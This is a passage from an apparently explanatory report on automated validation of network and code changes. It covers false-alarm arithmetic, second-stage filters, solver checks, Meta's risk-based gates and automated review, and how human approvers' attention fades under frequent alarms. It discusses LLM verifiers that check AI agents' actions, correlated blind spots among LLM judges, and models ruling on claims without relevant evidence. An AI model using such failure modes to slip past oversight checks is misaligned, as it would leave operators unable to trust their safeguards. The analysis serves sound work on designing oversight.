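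A supplier should report the base rate along with which incidents it counted, how it linked them to changes, and what share of the test set was faulty. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates because operators rarely know the true one. A validator with the error rates from Aether's SRv6 incident would have a precision of 8% if 1% of changes were faulty and 32% if 5% were.

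The detection rate is harder to estimate because faulty changes are scarce. SENTRY's 63% is based on 35 faulty changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 77%. Even a validator that caught all 35 could still miss 8% of faulty changes in the long run. Showing with 95% confidence that a validator misses fewer than 1% of faulty changes would require it to catch 299 in a row, and collecting that many would take about 12,500 changes at ING's base rate. Aether's repeated runs on the faulty SRv6 configuration would count as only one fault towards the 299.

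## Second checks that remove false alarms before a person sees them

A validator can stay strict and flag every doubtful change if a second check examines its flags before an approver sees them. This slower or more specialised check looks only at the flagged changes, drops the flags it judges false and forwards the rest to the approver.

The second check reviews only the changes that the first stage flagged, so it can't recover a missed fault. It can only remove flags, and some of the flags it removes will be correct.

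### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose the first stage has a detection rate *D* and a false alarm rate *F*, and the second check keeps a share *s* of the correct flags and a share *f* of the false ones. Then

detection rate = *sD*, and false alarm rate = *fF*.

The second check multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by *s*/*f*. If it dropped half of all flags at random, *s* and *f* would be equal, so the operator would lose half the detections and gain no precision.

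At ING's base rate, 24 of 1,000 changes would be faulty. With the rates from Aether's synthetic scenarios (94% detection, 53% false alarms), the first stage would raise 540 flags, of which 23 would be correct. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one filter of software warnings at the Chinese technology company Tencent kept 88% of the correct flags and 6% of the false ones. If the second check did the same, detection would fall from 94% to 83%, and the false alarm rate from 53% to 3%. About 51 flags would remain, 20 of them correct, so precision would rise from 4% to 39%, but about four faulty changes would go unflagged instead of one.

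Making the first stage less strict would lose far more detections than adding a good second check. In the signal detection model, raising the first stage's threshold until the false alarm rate fell to 3% would cut detection to about 35%. A good second check avoids most of that loss by adding evidence or better judgement.

An operator has to measure *s* and *f* on flagged changes, because a check that does well on ordinary changes may do worse on the difficult ones that get flagged. Even a flawless check can lower detection, because it also dismisses accidental test failures that flag faulty changes. In the earlier plan of twelve tests, this would reduce detection from 83% to 70%.

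### A separate verdict for missing evidence

A validator raises some flags because it found a fault and others only because it could not confirm something. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested LLM verifiers that approve or reject an AI agent's next action. In one setting, 14 of 29 wrong rejections carried a reason code for missing or unsupportive evidence. A validator with a third verdict, "could not verify", can treat such cases differently from failures.

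*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a strict rule for checking the work of AI agents. The model may answer "violated" only if it has a concrete counterexample and "satisfied" only if it has concrete support. The software changes either answer to "unknown" if the model cites no valid evidence for it. An answer based on evidence from before a change also becomes "unknown". On core1, this rule would have stopped a validator from treating possibly outdated traffic figures as proof of failure. It should also catch the opposite error, in which a malformed query returns nothing and the validator reports that the old SRv6 routes are gone.

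*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) leaves the final verdict to fixed code that combines the results of the individual checks. A claim counts as refuted only if a check finds a counterexample, while a check that fails to run leaves the claim unverified. Breaking a recommendation rather than a requirement doesn't refute a claim either. A new filter rule without logging would therefore not cause a failure if the model had classified logging as a recommendation.

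The third verdict, "could not verify", is most useful when it makes the validator look for the missing data. On border1, the agent could search for every rule whose address block contains the server, and test the search on a rule known to exist. If a complete list contained no matching rule, the failure would be real. If the map held no filter data, the agent could read the router's configuration directly. If that also failed, the approver would get a flag identifying the missing data. Treating "could not verify" as a pass would remove these flags with less work, but it would also let through every faulty change whose evidence is missing.

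Models don't always use the third verdict when they should. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the relevant evidence for 300 claims with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still reached a decision on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion on 21. When an auditor model had to accept a quotation for each decision, the smaller model's total fell only to 38, a difference that could easily be chance. The auditor accepted quotations from the unrelated passages.

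### Letting a solver decide

A second check can also use a deterministic tool instead of having an LLM interpret the evidence. For a reachability test, ordinary software can compare Batfish's result with the expected one.

An LLM can be a poor substitute for such a tool. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks. GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 plans that a program applying the task's rules had found invalid, and rejected one of 55 valid plans. A second check with those error rates would remove nearly all false alarms, but also 84% of the correct flags.

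The French company CLEARSY gives an LLM a different job in its work on ETCS, the European train control system. ETCS depends on trackside data such as speed limits and the positions of balises, the transponders between the rails. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe a process in which the LLM never issues a verdict on the data:

1. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, drafts a rule from the published specifications in a notation based on set theory and logic. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least five metres apart.
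2. An engineer checks that the rule matches the specification.
3. A solver applies the rule to the track data and returns "OK", "KO" with a counterexample, or "NONE" if the data contain nothing to which the rule applies.
4. An engineer reviews each counterexample before anyone acts on it, since the rule may be wrong instead of the data.

On a test track with planted errors, the solver applied 42 rules in about five minutes. It returned 28 OK, 7 KO and 7 NONE, and every KO matched a planted error. For instance, a rule about maximum loop length returned NONE because the track had no loops. Lecomte and Germain call NONE "a first-class outcome", since applying a rule doesn't confirm anything when there is nothing to check.

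The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset that the team prepared itself. The rules also cover only part of the specifications. Lecomte and Germain list 147 rules. The available track data can test 43 of them, and the team had written 22 of those. Testing the others requires decoding the balises' messages, simulating the train's onboard computer or knowing the operating procedures. The team had also written 60 rules of its own, mainly to check that the data are consistent.

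A solver checks only the rules people have written, so it misses errors that no rule covers. A wrong rule can let errors through or flag the same valid data on every run. Samani and Atkeson therefore accept a validator as a reference only "for the property it encodes". Batfish has similar limits, as Auge and colleagues note: it covers forwarding and filter rules but not traffic performance, and SRv6 needs an additional analyser.

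*ProofPatch* (2026) shows how few errors formal evidence can catch. It examined whether mathematical statements written for the proof checker Lean were faithful to their English originals. On 143 graduate-level statements, an LLM judge flagged 78, 40 of them correctly. A check based on evidence from Lean flagged only eight, seven of them correctly. Keeping only the judge's flags that this check confirmed would therefore have discarded at least 33 of the 40 correct ones.

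A narrow tool works better if it clears only the flags it can disprove and leaves the rest for a person. If it cleared 60% of false flags and left the others alone, *f* would be 40%, and the only detections lost would be accidental ones.

### Running the proposed fix

When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the fix provides a way to test the objection. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original and the corrected program on the available tests and on additional inputs that an LLM generates from the requirement. The result determines what happens to the rejection:

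- If both programs pass and produce the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that matters, and the filter reverses the rejection.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also reverses the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter returns to the original tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

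The filter cut the average false alarm rate across five models from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. Most models also missed slightly more buggy programs with the filter. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 0% to 1.8%.

Farrag tested the filter again with newer models and working tests, and found a smaller effect. Using hidden tests that the reviewing models had not seen, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections (32%), and the false alarm rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%. It also reversed 11 correct rejections, which raised the share of buggy programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%. With the tests as originally released, including the MBPP checks that never ran, it reversed 19 correct rejections.

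The effect was smaller partly because many of the "false" rejections were justified. In 82 of the 195 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 cases, and it supported the fix's output in 57 of those 64. Excluding programs with known defects, the filter reversed 30 of 58 false rejections, or 52%.

The second of the four rules is the most doubtful, because a model can find a real bug and still write a bad fix. When that happens and the tests don't cover the bug, the filter clears a faulty program. Without this rule, Farrag's filter lowered the false alarm rate only to 10.0%.

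The same idea could show that the flag on border1 is a false alarm. The validator would add the supposedly missing permission to a copy of the candidate and have Batfish compare the traffic that each version allows. Since an existing rule already covers the server, both versions would allow the same traffic and the validator could drop the flag. This works only if the digital twin contains the existing rule.

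Farrag warns that a project's tests may not cover the behaviour that a new change adds. In the trial, though, the examples printed in the requirements gave almost the same result as extensive hidden tests, partly because many reversals came from comparing the two programs on generated inputs. The false alarm rate with the printed examples was 8.5%. The fix should be used only as a test and not go live automatically, because 17.5% of the fixes that models proposed for programs labelled correct failed the tests or did not run.

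### Models told to refute a finding

Another approach is to have a second model try to refute the flag. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) applied this method to possible security flaws that LLM agents had found in widely used software. In the first round, one agent argued that the flaw was real, while two others that saw the claim but not the supporting argument tried to disprove it. A single refutation based on the code was enough to reject the finding. Findings that survived were then checked by a larger group of agents, a practical test, and finally a model from a different developer.

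The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The surviving findings led to four entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, one of them not yet public when Agarwal wrote. But Agarwal did not measure how many real flaws the process rejected, so *s* is unknown. When any one refuter can reject a finding, wrongful rejections add up, just as false alarms add up when any one test can flag a change. Five independent refuters that each wrongly dismissed 5% of real findings would together remove 23% of them.

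In an early failure, agents claimed that the way OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, responded to malformed messages could help an attacker decrypt data. All ten dedicated reviewers confirmed the claim, including some assigned to attack it. A fresh agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases. Two inputs that should have produced different responses if the claim were true produced identical ones. The reviewers had all assumed that correctly formatted padding meant the library had recovered the real key, which is true only for the original message. After this, Agarwal made a practical test mandatory.

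Reviewers can also agree on a wrong refutation. In lcms2, a colour management library, they unanimously rejected a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Later, an agent told to look for a way to exploit the flaw found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked.

A practical test can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In another library, wolfSSL, a test written to demonstrate a leak detected its own calculation instead of the library's behaviour, so it falsely confirmed the leak. The Codex agent in Farrag's study made a similar mistake when it ran only its own rewritten programs.

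### Filtering software warnings at Tencent

Tencent's software developers have to check many false alarms, much like an approver with a strict validator. The company's static analyser, which searches code for bugs without running it, is deliberately sensitive, and more than 90% of its warnings are false. Developers spend about ten minutes on each warning, and a second reviewer spends another ten on those that look false.

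Du and colleagues tested LLM filters on 433 of these warnings, 105 of them real bugs. Asking a model directly whether a warning was real hardly helped. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, kept 83% of the real bugs but also 74% of the false warnings. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses program analysis to find the conditions under which the code could reach the suspected error. The LLM then checks whether those conditions can all hold at once. Depending on the model, the method removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs.

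The table applies some of these results, and Farrag's, to the earlier queue of 1,000 changes. The shares come from software reviews, so the table only illustrates the trade-off.

| Second check | Correct flags kept (*s*) | False flags kept (*f*) | Final detection rate | Flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 94% | 540 | 4% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 74% | 78% | 402 | 5% |
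| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 75% | 2% | 71% | 27 | 62% |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 6% | 83% | 51 | 39% |
| Fix-guided filter, Farrag's re-test | 99.6% | 68% | 94% | 375 | 6% |

The fix-guided filter removes almost no correct flags but leaves most of the false ones. LLM4PFA with GPT-4o has the highest precision but removes a quarter of the correct flags.

Tencent expected a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs. The best version of LLM4PFA kept 88% of the 105 real bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, so its true rate may meet the target. Du and colleagues recommend using the filter to replace only one of the two rounds of human review. It takes at most about a minute and costs at most about $0.12 per warning, and its explanations also shorten the remaining review.

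Filters can also combine different kinds of check. At Meta, Becker and colleagues sorted failing tests with both fixed rules and LLM judges, which cut human review by about 70%. The rules and the judges agreed only modestly, which suggests that each added information the other lacked.

### Shared blind spots

A second check removes few false alarms if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that a share *c* of the false flags comes from a cause that also misleads the second check, which therefore keeps all of them. If it keeps a share *f*₀ of the others, then

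*f* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*₀.

If *f*₀ is 6% and half of the false flags are due to a shared cause, *f* rises to 53%. In the worked example, this would leave 274 false flags instead of 31 and reduce precision from 39% to 7%.

Asking the same model again removes few false alarms. When Farrag's models reviewed correct programs twice, the second answer reversed only 28 of 167 false rejections. A different model helps more, but less than a fully independent check would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there, which is the same kind of mistake as a false alarm.

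A more capable model does not necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture. On one leaderboard cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A model from another developer can still catch some errors. In one of Agarwal's projects, such a model found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that reviewers from the original model family had approved. Over the whole study, the final check by a different model accounted for only about 3% of all rejections, but it received only findings that had survived the earlier stages.

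Different evidence can help where another opinion can't, as when border1's own configuration settles a question that the network map leaves open.

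## What a flag costs and where to set the threshold

An approver must handle every flag that remains after the second check. A review costs far less than an outage, so if those were the only costs, an operator should review almost every change. But reviews also delay valid changes, and reviewers have limited time, so the threshold should usually be much higher.

### The break-even risk

Let *p* be the probability that a change is faulty, *L* the loss if the fault goes live, *h* the chance that a review stops it, and *r* the cost of the review. The review saves *phL* on average, so it is worth doing if

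*p* · *h* · *L* > *r*, or equivalently *p* > *r* / (*hL*).

Figures from the two banks give a rough estimate of the threshold. At the Royal Bank of Canada, Arulpragasam and colleagues report about four approvers and ten minutes per review. If each approver takes ten minutes and an hour of their time costs $100, *r* is about $67. Kapel and colleagues quote a 2014 estimate of $100,000 an hour for an infrastructure failure, so *L* is $100,000 for a one-hour outage. If a review stops 80% of faults, the threshold is 67 / 80,000, or 0.08%, so a review pays for itself if at least one change in 1,200 is faulty.

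The average change at ING is almost 30 times as risky as that, since 2.4% of changes there cause a serious incident. Changes that pass a validator would still need a review, because about 0.3% of them would be faulty at the error rates from Aether's synthetic scenarios.

The inputs are rough, but the threshold stays low over a wide range of values. It would be 0.33% if a review stopped only one fault in five, and 0.008% if the outage cost $1 million, the upper figure that Kapel and colleagues quote for a critical application. The least certain input is *h*, because the faults that reviewers stop cause no incidents to count.

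Both banks already review every change, so a flag there determines which changes get a longer look, and *h* should include only the faults that the ordinary review would miss. Suppose the ordinary review stops 80% of faults, and a full day's investigation at $800 would raise that to 90%. The investigation adds ten percentage points, so the threshold is 800 / 10,000, or 8%. None of the models tested at ING reached that precision, so on these assumptions their flags would justify a quick extra check but not a full day's investigation.

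### The cost of waiting

Holding a valid change has a cost too. If the delay costs *d*, a review is worth doing when

*p* · *h* · *L* > *r* + (1 − *p*) · *d*, or *p* > (*r* + *d*) / (*hL* + *d*).

If a flag delays a change by two days and each day costs $1,000 in postponed benefits, the threshold rises from 0.08% to 2.5%, with the other figures as before. That is slightly above the average risk at ING, so holding every change would now cost more than it saves.

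Delay can be especially expensive for security fixes, because attackers can exploit the flaw until the fix goes live. If the chance of a $1 million breach is 0.5% a day, a two-day hold costs $10,000 on average and the threshold rises to 11%. A validator that flags such a fix only because it touches sensitive code can therefore increase the operator's overall risk. The operator could reduce *d* by reviewing security fixes first.

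A release freeze is the strictest possible validator because it holds every change, which gives it a false alarm rate of 100%. Kurup and colleagues describe how freezes at Prime Video delay new features, cause pending changes to pile up, and make urgent updates need special handling.

### A queue close to capacity

The cost of delay also depends on how many other changes are waiting. Suppose a team can complete 60 reviews a week, flags arrive at random, and the length of a review varies. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from flag to decision, in weeks, is

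1 / (capacity − arrivals).

| Flags per week | Average time to a decision | In a 40-hour week | Average number of changes in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/30 of a week | 1.3 hours | 1 |
| 54 | 1/6 of a week | 6.7 hours | 9 |
| 58 | 1/2 of a week | 20 hours | 29 |
| 59 | 1 week | 40 hours | 59 |

Going from 54 to 58 flags a week adds only 7% to the workload but triples the delay. At 60 or more, the queue grows without limit. Reviewers would probably start skimming changes or approving them unread before that happened, which would lower *h*.

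Each extra flag also delays the other changes in the queue. If every waiting change costs $1,000 per working day, going from 54 to 55 flags a week costs $10,000 a week, because two more changes are waiting at any time. The extra review is then worthwhile only if the newly flagged change has at least a 13% chance of being faulty. Going from 58 to 59 costs $150,000 a week. That is more than the $80,000 the review would save even if the change were certainly faulty, so the team should drop a less suspicious flag to make room for the new one.

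This makes the false alarm rate decisive. If an operator makes 1,000 changes a week at ING's base rate, a validator with the error rates from Aether's SRv6 incident would raise 131 flags, more than twice what this team can review. A validator with Claude Haiku 5.5's error rates on hardware code would raise 41, and the average flag would get a decision in about two hours.

### Ranking changes for a fixed number of reviews

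A team that can review only 60 changes a week should choose the 60 where a review prevents the largest expected loss. If reviews take equally long and work equally well, it should rank changes by the probability of an outage (*p*) times its cost (*L*). A change with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million outage then comes before one with a 10% chance of causing a $10,000 outage. The threshold is the score of the lowest-ranked change the team has time to review, so it rises in a busy week.

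Kapel and colleagues similarly suggest sorting ING's changes into low, medium and high risk, handling the low-risk ones automatically and sending the riskiest to experts. Experts would also mark predictions as useful or not useful, and the thresholds would adapt.

Meta has published the most detailed figures on how many incidents such a ranking can catch. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested several models that score code changes by their risk of causing a severe incident. They trained the models on changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, 305 of which had caused a severe incident. The model then in use was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula with about a dozen inputs such as the size of the change and the author's experience. With that model, holding the riskiest 5% of changes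 would have caught 18.7% of the incidents, holding 10% would have caught 27.9%, and holding 50% would have caught 84.6%. The best LLM, which had also learned from Meta's past code changes, reached 26.2%, 42.3% and 88.5% at the same thresholds.

These totals make it possible to calculate how risky each part of the ranking was:

| Part of the ranking | Changes (approx.) | Incidents, regression | Share faulty, regression | Incidents, best LLM | Share faulty, best LLM |
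|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,050 | 57 | 0.63% | 80 | 0.88% |
| Next 5% | 9,050 | 28 | 0.31% | 49 | 0.54% |
| Next 40% | 72,400 | 173 | 0.24% | 141 | 0.19% |
| Safest 50% | 90,500 | 47 | 0.05% | 35 | 0.04% |

Even among the riskiest 5%, more than 99% of changes were valid. If an incident cost the same at Meta as in the bank example, the simple break-even risk of 0.08% would still justify reviewing the riskier half and passing the rest. Including the $2,000 cost of delay raises the threshold to 2.5%, which no part of the ranking would reach. A gate like this therefore makes sense only if incidents are very expensive or delays are cheap.

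Meta's gate held the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers were available to repair an outage, and the riskiest 50% in periods of very heavy use such as Black Friday, when an outage would affect more people. Authors whose changes were held could wait until the restriction ended or ask a manager for an exception.

"Captured" here means only that the gate would have held the change. If the author waited and released the same code on Monday, the fault could still cause an incident, though more engineers would be there to fix it. The study was a test on past data, so it did not measure *h*.

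### What Meta has reported since

By August 2025 the risk score had replaced Meta's major code freezes, according to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025). During one sensitive period in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, and the company reported minimal impact on production. Meta was also developing scores for configuration changes, but described that work as being at an earlier stage. Configuration changes are another large source of its incidents and the kind most like network changes.

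A later experiment, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, comes closer to measuring what a review achieves. The five-week randomised trial covered 15,794 code changes from the riskiest 5%, excluding configuration changes. Half went through the normal process. The other half got an extra reviewer and a warning that the author could bypass by giving a reason. In the second group, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from publication to release rose by only 0.45%.

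The small delay is encouraging because it suggests that a gate people can bypass keeps *d* low. The benefit is harder to judge because the trial did not count incidents. An author can sometimes lower a risk score by changing something that affects the score without fixing the fault, and some of the abandoned changes may have been valid.

Meta has also tried to make each review quicker. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that highlights the two blocks of code that most influenced the model's score. In past outages with a known cause, those blocks included a faulty line 54% of the time and made up 26% of the changed lines on average. Engineers who sent feedback mostly disliked the highlights, with 48 negative responses and 7 positive ones. Those who explained why complained that the tool often marked test files, generated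 code or boilerplate. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but highlighting the wrong code makes a review longer.

### A guard dog or a selective reviewer

Kapel and colleagues want a "guard dog" that favours detection over precision, because they consider missing a serious incident far worse than reviewing some extra valid changes. A flag at ING also prompts the engineer to take more care rather than rejecting the change. Kurup and colleagues prefer detection at Prime Video for much the same reason, and their model would send changes to a person instead of blocking them.

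The published settings don't really test this position, though. ING's measure gives most weight to passing valid changes, and the Prime Video team chose its threshold by F1, which weights precision and detection equally. Arulpragasam and colleagues sought a balance because they feared too many false alarms would make the advisory board stop trusting the tool.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for the code reviewer in Codex, its coding tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They want the reviewer to report the findings that maximise

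P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where each *C* is a cost. A finding is worth reporting if the result is above zero. This is the earlier rule with a cost of delay, except that the cost of a false alarm can also include lost trust. The same formula can therefore justify both positions, as these invented but plausible figures show:

| | Change that may cause an outage | Comment on a code change |
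|---|---|---|
| Saved by a correct flag | $80,000 | $500 |
| Cost of checking the flag | $67 | $17 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $2,000 | $500 |
| Probability needed to justify the flag | 2.5% | 52% |

Frequent false alarms are acceptable in the first column, where a flag is worth raising even if it is wrong 39 times out of 40. In the second column, a flag should be right more often than not. Checking a comment can also take much longer than the ten minutes assumed here. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled comments that seemed wrong at first and took an hour of work to confirm as right. If a check costs $100, the required probability that the flag is right rises to 60%.

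Developers seem to take OpenAI's reviewer seriously. They change the code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. In October 2025 it was handling over 100,000 outside code submissions a day. But the share of comments that lead to a change is not the same as precision, since a developer may ignore a correct comment or follow a pointless one. Trębacz and colleagues also don't report what share of all bugs the reviewer catches in use, so readers can't tell how many bugs it misses because of their choice.

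Some of the improvement came without a trade-off. In a comparison on open-source code, GPT-5 produced more important findings and fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the change. For a network validator, the equivalent would be a digital twin with complete data.

Whether a flag blocks the change also affects both sides of the calculation. A blocking flag forces someone to respond, which raises *h*, but every false alarm then causes a delay and takes up a review. A comment delays nobody, but the change's author can ignore it. Suppose a noisy commenting tool detects 90% of faults and authors act on 30% of its correct comments, while a selective tool detects 60% and authors act on 80%. The noisy tool stops 27% of faults and the selective one stops 48%. A tool that only comments may therefore need high precision to prevent the most faults,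 even when the stakes are high.

An operator can choose different settings for different systems. Trębacz and colleagues let developers adjust the balance for each project with written instructions, and they consider an over-sensitive checker acceptable for training a model, where no person reads its alarms. An operator could likewise make a change validator stricter for a core router than for a test server.

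### More changes for each reviewer

AI is also making review time scarcer, because it helps engineers write more changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of code changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

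The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not increase, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues had no incident data, and they studied only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools.

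Similar growth would overwhelm the team in the queue example. Its weekly flags would rise from 54 to 167, while its capacity would rise from 60 reviews to 90. To keep the team only as busy as before, the validator would have to flag less than half the share of changes it did before. With Meta's older regression model, cutting the gate from 10% of changes to 5% would have reduced the share of incidents captured from 27.9% to 18.7%. An operator in this position needs a better validator to keep catching the same share of faults with the reviewers it has.

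Meta now also uses its ranking to save reviewers' time on the lowest-risk changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve low-risk code changes without human review. A change must meet fixed eligibility rules, have a low enough risk score and pass an LLM review. For AI tools with a good safety record, the safest 50% of changes can qualify on the score, while for human authors the default is 5%. Some changes by human authors can also go live before review, which avoids the delay but means the review can't stop a fault before release.

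RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released about 331,000 of them. The incident rate among the changes it reviewed was one-fiftieth of the rate among other changes. Much of that difference must come from selection, since RADAR is meant to pick out safe changes, such as the removal of unused code. When the 2024 study split changes by risk score alone, the safer half had between one-eighth and one-fifth of the incident rate of the riskier half.

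The low rate therefore doesn't show that automated review is as good as human review. To show that, Meta would need to know how many of the faults a human reviewer would have stopped. Experts examined the incidents linked to RADAR and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If they were right, *h* was close to zero for those changes, and even a quick review would not have been worth the time.

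## What a human approver can absorb

The calculations so far treat *h*, the chance that a review stops a fault, as a fixed number, but it may depend on the validator. An approver who has just dismissed twenty false flags may give the next flag less attention than it deserves. A validator that catches more faults but also raises more false flags could therefore let more faults reach production, so an operator has to judge the validator and the approver together.

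### Validator and approver as one system

Here *h* applies to flagged faulty changes. Let *c* be the share of flagged valid changes that the approver clears. If changes that pass the validator go live without further scrutiny, then

joint detection rate = *Dh*, and share of valid changes finally blocked = *F*(1 − *c*).

The table applies this to 1,000 changes at ING's base rate, 24 of them faulty. The noisy validator has the error rates from Aether's synthetic scenarios (94% detection, 53% false alarms). The quieter one is the same validator with a higher threshold. It detects 80% of faults and, under the signal detection model, flags 26% of valid changes. The values of *h* and *c* are assumptions.

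| | *h* | *c* | Joint detection rate | Faulty changes stopped | Valid changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy validator, every flag blocks | – | – | 94% | 23 | 517 |
| Noisy validator, attentive approver | 0.9 | 0.95 | 85% | 20 | 26 |
| Noisy validator, tired approver | 0.5 | 0.95 | 47% | 11 | 26 |
| Quieter validator, attentive approver | 0.9 | 0.95 | 72% | 17 | 13 |

An attentive approver approves about 490 valid changes that the validator flagged and lets through only two of the faults it caught. But if fatigue cuts *h* to 0.5, the noisy validator stops fewer faults than the quieter one. On detection alone, the noisy validator is worth keeping only if the approver still stops at least about 77% of the flagged faults (0.72 / 0.94 ≈ 0.77).

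Raising the threshold may not be enough to restore the approver's attention. It would cut the number of flags from 540 to 275, but 93% would still be false. A second check with the error rates of Tencent's best filter would leave 51 flags, 61% of them false. With an attentive approver, joint detection would then be 74%.

Fatigue is also hard for others to notice. Suppose *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 because the approver approves four of every nine flagged changes without reading the flags. The approver then blocks 14 valid changes instead of 26 and decides faster. Engineers would probably welcome both effects, and the operator would learn of the missed faults only through outages.

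### Laboratory evidence on false alarms

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act when none does. For an approver, compliance means stopping a change that the validator flags, and reliance means approving one that it passes. In principle, compliance should depend on how often flags are correct, and reliance on how often passes are correct.

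*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm to help them, and the other three each had a different one. The first alarm was always right, the second never missed a failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials, and the third never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

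The alarm prone to false alerts had a precision of 56%, almost the same as Aether's in the IS-IS incident. Students who used it still acted on 93% of the true alerts, compared with 96% for the perfect alarm, so *h* hardly fell. But they took 1.69 seconds to respond instead of 0.41, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alerts, so *c* was only 0.65. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm (a *d* of 2.0 compared with 3.0).

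False alarms also reduced reliance. Students steered worse even while the alarm was silent, when they could safely have ignored the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable and stop distinguishing between its two kinds of error. An approver who distrusted a validator in this way would start rechecking the changes it passed as well, leaving less time for the ones it flagged.

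The experiment shows that false alarms can do harm even when people keep responding to true alarms. But each group had only about eight students, who made decisions in seconds and learned after every trial whether they had been right. An approver may wait weeks for that feedback or never get it.

Results from later studies differ on how strong the effect is. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) reviews driving simulator experiments. Some found that drivers complied less when false alarms were frequent, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable.

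People often trust good alarms too little as well. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but their reliance rises by less than the improvement warrants. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several studies in which a person working with an alarm system was worse at telling real problems from harmless ones than the system alone. So if an operator replaces a noisy validator with a precise one, approvers may not take its flags seriously right away.

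### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The best evidence against a "cry wolf" effect comes from professionals at work. American air traffic control centres use software that warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined aircraft tracks around 495 of these alerts. They found that 45% were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

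Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they did not respond more slowly, and there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. In many cases controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on nearly the same data, adds that aircraft did not come too close to each other more often at these centres. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software needed no substantial change.

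This is strong evidence that false alarms don't always wear people down. Controllers could safely ignore false alerts because they were watching the aircraft themselves and often knew about a conflict before the software alerted them. A network engineer who knows border1 well could do the same with a false flag.

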